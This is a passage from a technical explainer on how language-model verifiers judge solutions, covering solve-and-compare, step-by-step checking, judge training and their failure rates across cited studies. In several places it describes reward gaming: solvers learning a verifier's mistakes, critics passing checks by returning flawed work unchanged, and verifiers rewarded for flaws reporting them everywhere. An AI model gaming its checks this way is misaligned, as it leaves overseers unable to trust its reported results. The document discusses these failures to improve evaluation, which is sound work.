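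A developer can estimate m for a pair of models by having both answer the same questions several times. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) collects five answers per model, which makes 25 pairings per question. Suppose the solver's wrong answers to one question are 7, 7 and 9, the verifier's are 7 and 9, and their other answers are right. Both are wrong in six pairings and give the same wrong answer in three of those, so m is 0.5 for that question. The paper's own measure divides instead by the 19 pairings in which at least one model is wrong, which gives about 0.16. That measure is useful for comparing pairs of models, but it would be too low as an estimate of m.

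### Hard problems and strong solvers

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and 14 open models, each as both solver and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Verifiers accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, as would be expected if they solved each problem themselves and compared answers. The explanations discussed earlier show that these rejections often involved mistakes in the verifier's own solution.

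The rate at which verifiers rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with problem difficulty. This also fits the simple model if m is low. With m = 0.1, lowering s from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the share of wrong answers accepted only from 1% to 7%.

The strength of the solver mattered much more for catching wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Shared mistakes alone probably don't explain this difference. The wrong solutions from both solvers came from the same set of problems, so s was the same. To accept 83% of the strong solver's wrong answers purely by comparison, Qwen2.5-72B would have had to get at least 83% of those problems wrong and make the same mistake as Qwen3-32B nearly every time.

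Zhou and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation. Weak solvers make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, but when strong solvers make an early mistake, such as missing a case, the rest of the solution is consistent with it. A verifier that reads such a solution may accept it. This is a reason to hide the derivation until the verifier has reached its own answer. The verifier can still make the same mistake independently, but it can't copy it from the solution.

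The results also suggest that a cheap solver with a good verifier can be nearly as useful as an expensive solver, at least where the cheap solver's errors are easy to spot. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 points below that of the larger Gemma2-27B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. On hard mathematics problems, even the better verifiers' average accuracy on right and wrong answers levelled off at about 65%.

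### When the verifier cannot answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested something very close to solve-and-compare by giving judge models their own answers as references. The questions covered mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. In one test, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect response and had to choose the better one. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

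| Reference given to GPT-4o | All questions | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o judged better overall when it had its own answer, which supports the old advice to solve a problem before judging someone else's solution. But the benefit came entirely from questions it could answer, and on the others agreement was close to chance. This is hard to see in the average whenever a judge can answer most of the questions, and users often most need help with the questions it can't answer.

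A correct reference removes most of the problem, so it is worth giving the judge one when available. Krumdick and colleagues report that when grading one response at a time, a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, did better with human-written references than GPT-4o did with its own (0.63 against 0.52). When choosing between two responses, GPT-4o was still ahead (0.64 against 0.56). References also need checking. The team found that 15 of 40 GPT-4-written references in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, were wrong or inconsistent, and that a deliberately wrong reference was worse than none.

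The annotators marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong, not just the final answer, so some of the disagreement may come from flawed steps that GPT-4o overlooked.

### Which verifier to pair with which solver

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit of a verifier by its gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

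The gain is the predicted improvement in accuracy if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In the worked example, it is 39 points with m = 0.1 and 36 with m = 0.5. In trials with 144 pairs of models, the prediction became more reliable as the limit on attempts rose from three to ten.

Across nine sets of problems, verification helped least when a model checked its own solutions and most when the solver and verifier came from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Strong solvers were more likely than weak ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled the solver's.

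Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. A higher m would produce the same pattern even in a verifier that never read the reasoning, because models that reason similarly also make the same mistakes. Both explanations support choosing a verifier that differs from the solver.

Self-verification may also add little because some models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek family's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

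Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that test factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. For a puzzle such as Sudoku, the verifier can check a completed grid against the rules much faster than it can solve the puzzle. Solve-and-compare is a poor choice for such problems because it does unnecessary work and rejects valid solutions that differ from the verifier's own.

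### Solving a problem or choosing between answers

When two solvers disagree, a third model can read both solutions and choose between them, or it can solve the problem itself and vote. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared these options on three sets of mathematics problems, using eight open models as solvers and judges. For the four largest judges, voting did at least as well on average as choosing. Choosing barely beat using the better of the two solvers alone, with an average improvement of 0.9 points when Qwen 2.5 14B was the judge and 0.3 when Llama 3.1 70B was.

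The judges' main weakness was favouring the generally stronger solver even when it was wrong. When only the weaker solver had the right answer, judges often chose it less than 20% of the time. Word choice or grammatical patterns alone were also enough to predict 70% to 75% of the judges' decisions. Style may not have caused these decisions, because stronger solvers may have a recognisable style and are also right more often, but the result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong solvers' mistakes are persuasive.

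When only the answer matters, having the models read the solutions was therefore no better than having them ignore the solutions, and sometimes worse. These models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at reading solutions.

### What the simple model leaves out

If verifiers only compared answers, their acceptance rate for flawed solutions with right answers would equal their solve rate, s, so better problem solvers would accept more of them. The models that Sun and colleagues tested on VAIR could solve nearly all the problems, yet even o1 accepted only about three quarters of the flawed solutions, and the best recent models accepted far fewer. Assuming that verifiers only compare answers therefore overstates how many flawed solutions such verifiers accept.

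Suppose the verifier in the worked example also reads the steps. It catches 80% of the flawed solutions it would otherwise accept, whether their answers are right or wrong, and never rejects a sound solution for its steps. The results with m = 0.5 then change as follows.

| | Compares answers only | Also checks steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 560 | 458 |
| Share with the right answer | 96% | 99% |
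| Share with sound steps | 77% | 94% |
| Right answers rejected | 60 | 146 |

Someone who needs sound reasoning should prefer the second verifier. For someone who needs only answers, it improves accuracy slightly, because step checking catches most of the mistakes that the solver and verifier share. But it also rejects another 86 right answers. That may not matter in best-of-N selection, where there are other candidates, but it would matter if each problem had only one candidate solution. Real step checkers also reject some sound solutions, so they would lose even more right answers.

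### Where the method fails by design

Solve-and-compare cannot verify proofs, which have no final answer to compare. The verifier could write its own proof, but this would show only that the statement is true, which it can be even if the candidate's proof is wrong. Research problems that ask for more than a proof often have the same difficulty. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves majority voting out of its comparison of verification methods because the validity of research solutions often can't be reduced to a single answer.

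The method also fails on problems the verifier can't solve. As s approaches zero, the verifier rejects nearly every right answer, and the few answers it accepts are mostly wrong ones that the solver also reached. Reading the solution can still help. Son and colleagues had models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The gap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions shrank sharply as problems got harder for the model, but some gap remained even on problems the model almost never solved, where comparing answers alone could not have produced one.

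Son and colleagues also tried judging a candidate solution by showing it to a model and checking whether it helps the model solve a related problem with a known answer. A correct method should help. For GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the chance of ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one from 71% to 80%. Ordinary judging worked better on an easier set of competition problems, where a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, could often succeed without help. The approach also requires related problems with known answers, which may be almost as hard to obtain as the answer to the original problem.

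Comparing final answers is not enough for teaching, even when the verifier solves every problem correctly. The student in the coat example would be told that 100 is right, keep using the faulty method, and get the next coat problem wrong. A student who answers 96 would learn that the answer is wrong but not which step caused the error. A tutor built this way could mark homework that asks only for answers, but it would have to check the working to explain a mistake.

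The method is also unsuitable for rewarding good reasoning in training, as the earlier GRPO example showed. The verifier's own mistakes add a problem that a known correct answer would avoid. If the verifier always got 96 for the coat problem in that example, it would reward only the two solutions that end in 96, and training would make the sound solution less likely and the common mistake more likely. Sampling more solutions wouldn't help, because the verifier would repeat its mistake. A solver trained this way could gradually learn the verifier's errors, which would raise m and make the verifier less able to catch them.

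## Getting a verifier to examine the steps

Proofs, teaching and training on good reasoning all need a verifier that checks the steps. The easiest method is to change the verifier's prompt, and the one that takes the most effort is to retrain the verifier. Most studies of these methods report a single score for all flawed solutions, whether the final answer is right or wrong. That score can rise because the verifier rejects more wrong answers, so an increase is only indirect evidence that the verifier catches more flawed reasoning behind right answers.

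### Stricter instructions

The obvious first step is to tell the verifier not to accept a solution just because its answer is right. Sun and colleagues gave four open models a short prompt that told them to act as a strict mathematics teacher and mark solutions incorrect if they contain logical gaps, invalid steps or invented premises, "even if their final numerical answer happens to match the right answer". All four models still judged VAIR's flawed solutions much less reliably than they solved the problems.

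The experiment does not isolate the effect of strictness, because the short prompt also dropped the six graded examples and replaced the 0-to-3 scale with a choice between correct and incorrect. The short prompt also didn't mention the order of the steps, so a model could pass a shuffled solution without breaking an explicit rule. Still, a plain warning about right answers clearly wasn't enough. This fits Vaugrante and Hagendorff's finding that detailed prompts made judges less lenient but rarely much more accurate.

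Another easy change is to let the verifier reason at length before its verdict. Wang and colleagues tested several models with and without extended reasoning on PRIME, where a verdict has to cover both the working and the answer. Extended reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 77% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77% to 86%. Their accuracy on the final answer alone rose by less than 4 points, so most of the improvement seems to have come from judging the working. But this is only a partial remedy, because the graders that did badly on VAIR were already reasoning at length.

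### One step at a time, with a list of errors

Guo and colleagues built ParaStepVerifier, which calls a language model separately for each step of a solution. A program first splits the solution into steps and merges very short ones with their neighbours. For each step, the model sees the whole solution but judges only whether that step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It looks for four kinds of error: guessing from examples or patterns, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies. ParaStepVerifier rejects the whole solution if any step fails.

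They tested it on MathOlympiadEval, their set of 204 solutions with expert annotations. They also tried the list of errors without the separate calls, and the separate calls without the list. Their F1 score differs from the one in ProcessBench. If f solutions are flawed, and the verifier rejects r solutions of which c are flawed, then

F1 = 2c/(r + f).

The formula lets readers recover some counts from the published scores. On the 56 OpenMathReasoning problems, 26 solutions were flawed and 30 were sound, so a verifier with an F1 of 75.86 must have rejected 32 solutions, 22 of them flawed. The table shows the results with Gemini-2.0-flash as the verifier.

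| Method | F1, all 204 | Flawed rejected, of 26 | Sound rejected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole solution | 75.9 | 16 | 9 |
| One verdict, with the list of errors | 82.8 | 22 | 12 |
| Separate calls, without the list | 73.7 | 16 | 11 |
| Separate calls, with the list (ParaStepVerifier) | 83.4 | 22 | 10 |

Of the 26 flawed solutions, 22 had right answers, so a perfect answer matcher would have rejected only four. ParaStepVerifier must have caught at least 18 of those 22. For this model, nearly all of the improvement came from the list of errors. A single verdict with the list caught as many flawed solutions as ParaStepVerifier, and separate calls without the list caught no more than a single plain verdict.

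Both changes also helped other models. Qwen3-32B's overall F1 rose from 62.8 to 71.6 with separate calls, 77.1 with the list and 82.6 with both. These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the 204 solutions are flawed and a verifier that rejected everything would score in the 70s. The comparison may also favour the new method, because the prompt for the single verdict included an instruction to explain "how the proof correctly solves the problem", which implies that the proof is correct.

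Separate calls also give the verifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly fails 5% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of sound solutions with five steps, and 40% of those with ten. The solutions in MathOlympiadEval averaged five steps.

ParaStepVerifier cost about 2.6 times as much as a single verdict: $0.97 instead of $0.37 for the whole dataset with Gemini-2.0-flash. Running the calls in parallel kept the extra time to 13% to 54%, depending on the model. Adding a list of errors to an existing prompt costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to try that first.

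### Limiting what the verifier sees

ParaStepVerifier shows the model the later steps, including the answer, so the model can still accept a flawed step because the answer is right. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for theoretical physics calculations that shows its verifier much less of the solution. The language model solving the problem records each assumption, derivation and result as an entry in a ledger, and lists the earlier entries each one depends on. When the model requests a check of an entry, a separate verifier sees only that entry and the earlier ones listed for it.

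This should help with missing steps. In the class problem, suppose the entry "12 + 8 = 20" lists only "24/2 = 12" as a dependency. The verifier has nothing to support the 8 and should reject the entry. A verifier that can see the whole problem may work out that 24/3 = 8 and fill the gap itself, as many graders of VAIR seem to have done.

Two features of the system weaken this protection. Morgensztern and colleagues also tell the verifier to derive the result again by another route where it can, which is solve-and-compare applied to a single step. The model solving the problem chooses which entries to submit, so it may never submit the faulty one. Before the system releases an answer, a second verifier reviews the whole ledger and looks for missing steps, but it works backwards from the answer and so sees it. The team used the system to prove a theorem about the geometry of string theory and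 found it more reliable than ordinary chat interfaces. That judgment comes from their experience using it and doesn't show how many errors the verifiers caught.

Outside a system like this, solutions rarely list their dependencies. A developer could have another model add them, but that model might supply the missing ones from its own knowledge.

A simpler option is to withhold the answer, either by cutting the solution off before the result or by showing each step with only the steps before it. The effect on graders is uncertain. Sun and colleagues found that replacing right answers with wrong ones changed half or more of the verdicts, but they did not try removing the answers. Process reward models already score each step without seeing the later ones, and the best of those tested on VAIR still failed to detect half of the missing steps. On easy problems, a verifier can also work out the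 answer without being shown it. Withholding the answer may reduce answer matching, but it won't make a verifier look for gaps.

### Asking for the flaw or a repair

A verifier that has to identify the first faulty step and explain the error gives its user something to check, but someone has to judge the explanation. Kong and colleagues found that about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections of invalid proofs came with a wrong or inadequate reason.

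Asking for a repair looks easier to automate. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a critic on critiques it had written itself, using repairs to filter them. They gave the model each solution alongside a reference solution with the right answer. Without the reference, it tended to approve faulty steps. The model analysed the reference for the main ideas and likely pitfalls, then went through the other solution, stopped at the first error and rewrote the rest. The same model then checked each repaired solution without the reference, and the team kept a critique only if this check found no errors. This left 342,000 of 665,000 critiques, and the team trained on 170,000 of those.

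The trained critic worked without references. Its average F1 for locating the first error and correcting it rose from 37.8 to 45.0 on ProcessBench and PRM800K. In a smaller trial, leaving out the second pass lowered this score by 3 points. The second pass helped partly because it removed critiques that objected only to the final answer.

A repair is much weaker evidence that the critic found the mistake when the original answer is already right. Suppose a critic has to repair the coat student's solution, and the examiner applies answer matching to the repair, accepting any that ends in 100. The critic can pass by returning the solution unchanged. It can also pass by ignoring the student's work and writing "80 ÷ 0.8 = 100", which shows that it can solve the problem but not that it found the mistake.

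The second pass in the training method is more demanding because the model reads the whole repaired solution, but it can still fail in a similar way. If the critic finds no fault in the student's solution, the "repaired" solution is the same as the original, and a model that accepts flawed steps when the final answer is right will approve it. The critique then enters the training data as an example of good judgment. Tang and colleagues also sort the original solutions into correct and incorrect by their final answers, so the student's solution would count as correct from the start.

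A better test is to apply the repaired method to a new problem. For the second coat, which costs 60 after 25% off, the student's method gives 75 and a sound repair gives 80. A developer can automate this test wherever the numbers are easy to change. But the test would not expose a missing step in a sound method, because the method would still work.

### Separate checks for the answer and the working

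A verifier that gives a single verdict on a whole solution may base it on the final answer. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used two separate checks in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They wanted to compare the style of model-written solutions to competition problems, and first had to exclude the incorrect ones. GPT-OSS-120B compared each final answer with the known one, then checked the solution for completeness, meaning that each step had to follow from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. A solution had to pass both checks.

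They compared the results with GPT-5.4's judgment of the full solution in 200 cases.

| Check | Agreement with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 73.0% |
| Completeness only | 88.0% |
| Both | 91.5% |

The answer check alone disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 54 solutions, presumably mostly because they had right answers but flawed working. Adding the completeness check reduced the disagreements to 17. Petrov and colleagues inspected these and found the combined check was right in 4 and wrong in 13, giving it an accuracy of 93.5%.

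In 10 of the 13 errors, the check accepted a solution with an important step missing. In two others, it rejected a sound solution that used the same argument several times without spelling out the analogy. In the last, it wrongly rejected a solution because the problem was confusingly worded. Overlooking missing steps is therefore the main weakness here too, even though the completeness check is designed to find them.

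If nearly all of the 54 solutions were flawed but had right answers, about one in five such solutions passed. The true share may be higher because Petrov and colleagues inspected only the disagreements, and GPT-5.4, which also passed many incomplete solutions on VAIR, may have accepted some of the same flawed solutions.

The second check adds one call to an open model per solution. Using GPT-5.4 for the whole benchmark would have cost about $4,800, while GPT-OSS-120B took less than an hour on hardware the team already had. It also did far better than OPC-R1-8B, a small model trained specifically to check proofs, which agreed with the corrected verdicts only 71.5% of the time.

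### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

If changes to the prompt and input aren't enough, a developer can train the verifier. The labels then have to reflect whether the steps are correct, which is why filtering by agreement between two labelling methods helped with process reward models. But even with perfect labels, if only the verdict is rewarded, a verifier that rejects the coat solution because it is too short gets the same reward as one that notices that 20% of 80 is 16.

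Two teams have studied this in judges that choose the better of two replies. This differs from checking a solution, but both tasks allow only two verdicts, so a judge can often be right for a bad reason.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke experts' explanations into separate points and measured how many of these a judge also gave. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the reply that the experts preferred. o3's explanation matched three of the experts' four points and included the facts that the other reply broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini's explanation matched none. It listed the emoji and the heading that promised fewer than 100 characters as strengths, but o3-mini didn't count the characters.

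The team then trained judges with two rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the experts', so a judge had to get both right to earn a high reward.

| | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' points matched, same kind of data as training | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
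| Experts' points matched, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one reply without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judges' reasons worse on both datasets, although during training these judges learned to choose the right reply about as well as those given the combined reward. The combined reward improved the reasons a lot on familiar data but by only 1.4 points on creative writing, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge's verdicts then contradicted its reasons.

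On JudgeBench, a separate test of difficult judgments, a 14B model reached 79.1% accuracy when trained with the combined reward and 70.0% when trained with a reward for the verdict alone. On the test's mathematics questions, the combined reward raised the 14B model's accuracy from 78.6% to 91.1%, but a 30B model scored 82.1% with either reward, so the benefit for checking mathematics is uncertain.

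In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a different team, Wang and colleagues, gave a judge a bonus when its verdict was right and its main criticisms resembled a person's. A wrong verdict earned nothing, whatever the criticisms. The bonus raised a 7B judge's average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (Their table gives the second average as 64.8%, but the seven scores in it average 63.4%.)

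The main drawback is that this method needs human critiques for comparison. When GPT-5-mini judged directly whether a critique was sound, it was right in only 49% of 49 cases. When it compared the critique's main points with a person's, it was right in 86%. Human critiques are expensive to collect for a large dataset, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus for examples without one. This added 26% to the training time for a 7B judge and 17% for a 32B one.

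Wang and colleagues note in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that Shao and colleagues used a similar method for proofs, with a second verifier that penalised the first for inventing defects. Without this penalty, a verifier rewarded for finding flaws could learn to report them everywhere.

### Training solvers with step checks

A verifier that examines the steps can also improve the solver. In PRIME, Wang and colleagues found that 17% of model-written responses to 2,500 science and engineering questions had the right answer but a flawed derivation. To avoid reinforcing such responses, they rewarded the solver only when the answer was right and the verifier accepted the derivation.

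In the earlier GRPO example, this change would give the sound solution to the coat problem a reward of 1 and the other three solutions a reward of 0. The mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the sound solution would get an adjustment of +1.73 and the student's solution would get −0.58. Before the change, both got +1.

The new reward raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base by 8.3 points on AIME 2024, 9.1 on AIME 2025 and 7.3 on BeyondAIME, compared with a reward for answers alone. Verifiers that scored higher on PRIME also produced better solvers, and PRIME scores explained over 92% of the variation in the results. Checking the derivation therefore made the solver more accurate, but these scores count only right answers, so they don't measure how many of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

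Mang and colleagues measured this with human annotators. Their rubric reward scores a solution's reasoning against a marking scheme for the problem. It produced more solutions with sound reasoning than a reward for final answers did, but about as many with flawed reasoning and right answers. One possible reason is that the model giving the reward still accepted some flawed reasoning.

### The cost in sound solutions

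Every remedy that makes a verifier stricter risks rejecting sound work, especially terse solutions that leave routine steps to the reader. Kong and colleagues found that this can happen often on difficult proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 21% of valid proofs and accepted 27% of invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 4% of valid proofs but accepted 62% of invalid ones.

The better choice depends on how common flawed solutions are. The table applies those rates to 1,000 solutions with right answers.

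| Share that are flawed | Verifier | Sound solutions rejected | Share of accepted solutions that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Strict (GPT-5.5's rates) | 168 | 92% |
| 20% | Lenient (Claude Opus 4.8's rates) | 32 | 86% |
| 50% | Strict (GPT-5.5's rates) | 105 | 75% |
| 50% | Lenient (Claude Opus 4.8's rates) | 20 | 61% |

When 20% of the solutions are flawed, the strict verifier improves the accepted solutions by 6 points but rejects 136 more sound ones. When half are flawed, it improves them by 14 points and rejects 85 more sound ones. Kong and colleagues chose proofs that are hard to judge, so both verifiers would probably do better on ordinary solutions, but the same trade-off applies.

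When a verifier rejects a sound but terse solution, the harm is harder to notice in training. The solution gets the same reward as a wrong one, so the solver may learn to write out every trivial step.

How much detail a solution needs also depends on the reader. Petrov and colleagues point out that experts may prefer a compressed argument because they can supply the omitted steps, while beginners benefit from seeing them. The verifier's instructions should therefore specify who will read the solution and what that reader can fill in.

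Kong and colleagues distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones, and a verifier could use this distinction to reject fewer sound solutions. It can reject a solution outright for a fatal error, but return a solution with a recoverable error to the solver and ask for the missing justification. Similarly, when the final review in *Solver Agent* fails, the verifier lists the faulty entries and the corrections they need, and the solver has to make them before the system releases an answer. If the solver can't fill a gap, the gap was probably more than a matter of style. Returning a solution takes another round of solving and checking, and it isn't possible when the author is no longer available, as with an examination script.

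### When there is no answer to match

Open-ended problems help show whether a verifier lacks the ability to check steps or fails to use it. On Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 missed most of the incorrect steps even though there was rarely a final answer to distract it. Hiding the answer from such a verifier would help little, and a stronger model is the better remedy.

GPT-5 is different because it did well on Hard2Verify but much worse on VAIR's easier mathematics. So clearer rules about gaps and the order of steps, or checking the reasoning separately, should help more than switching to another model.

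### Choosing a remedy and testing it again

A developer can choose between these remedies with a few measurements.

1. Run the test described earlier, including natural solutions from the solver whose work the verifier will judge. Record how many sound solutions the verifier rejects, as well as the step gap.

2. Read the explanations for the flawed solutions it accepted. If it noticed the flaws and excused them, add a list of errors and graded examples that show which gaps lose marks. If it missed them, try longer reasoning, then a separate completeness check, then one call per step.

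3. If it still misses them, test it on open-ended problems. A verifier that fails there too needs replacing or retraining. Before retraining, make sure that people have labelled the reasoning in at least part of the data, since labels based on answers would teach the same fault again.

4. Change one thing at a time and use the same solutions before and after. If the new version catches b flawed solutions that the old one missed, and misses c that the old one caught, the detection rate rises by (b − c)/n, with a margin of error of roughly 2√(b + c)/n, where n is the number of flawed solutions. With n = 200, b = 40 and c = 10, the rise is 15 points, plus or minus 7. Do the same for the sound solutions, where the change should be close to zero.

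5. Confirm the chosen version on solutions that played no part in the choice, because the best of several versions will usually look better than it is. Repeat the test whenever the verifier, the prompt or the solver changes. A stronger solver makes less obvious mistakes, so a verifier that was good enough for the old one may not be good enough for the new one.
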